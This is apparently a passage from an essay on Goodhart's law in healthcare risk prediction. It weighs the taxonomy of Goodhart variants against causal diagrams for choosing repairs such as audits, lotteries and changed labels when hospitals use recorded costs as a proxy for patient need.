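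Three research groups found repairs without needing the four variants. Guerdan and colleagues drew a diagram with arrows from the treatment to both the true outcome and the recorded one, and derived their correction from assumptions of this kind. Ensign and colleagues adapted a method from survey statistics, and Obermeyer and colleagues treated their problem as a choice of label.

The diagram can also be more specific than the taxonomy. Random billing errors and unequal access to care both lead to regressional Goodhart, but training on more patients averages out only the random errors. Extra diagnoses and selective enrolment are both adversarial Goodhart, but an audit of medical records can help only with extra diagnoses. An organisation that knew only the variant's name could easily choose the wrong repair in either case.

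The taxonomy is more useful for optimisation pressure, which an ordinary causal diagram leaves out. In the earlier example with two equally ill groups, tightening the cut-off on recorded costs from the top half of group A to the top 3 per cent reduced group B's relative admission rate from 0.72 to 0.42, without changing any arrow in the diagram. Thinking about selection suggests a repair that doesn't involve the label: filling the places by lottery from a larger pool. If the hospital drew lots among everyone above the lower cut-off, the relative rate would return to 0.72, but the average need of the group A patients it admitted would fall sharply, from 1.60 to 0.56.

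A regulator who considers the adversarial variant will also ask who would gain from a new measure. The sceptic can fairly reply that economists already model incentives, as Björkegren and colleagues do, without calling the problem Goodhart's law. On this evidence, the taxonomy helps little in choosing a repair, but it is a useful checklist of problems a repair might leave unsolved. For example, before a hospital replaces cost with a count of chronic conditions, it should ask whether its nurses will uncover more conditions in the patients they visit, and whether anyone's pay will depend on the count. A diagram based only on records from before the change could easily omit both possibilities.
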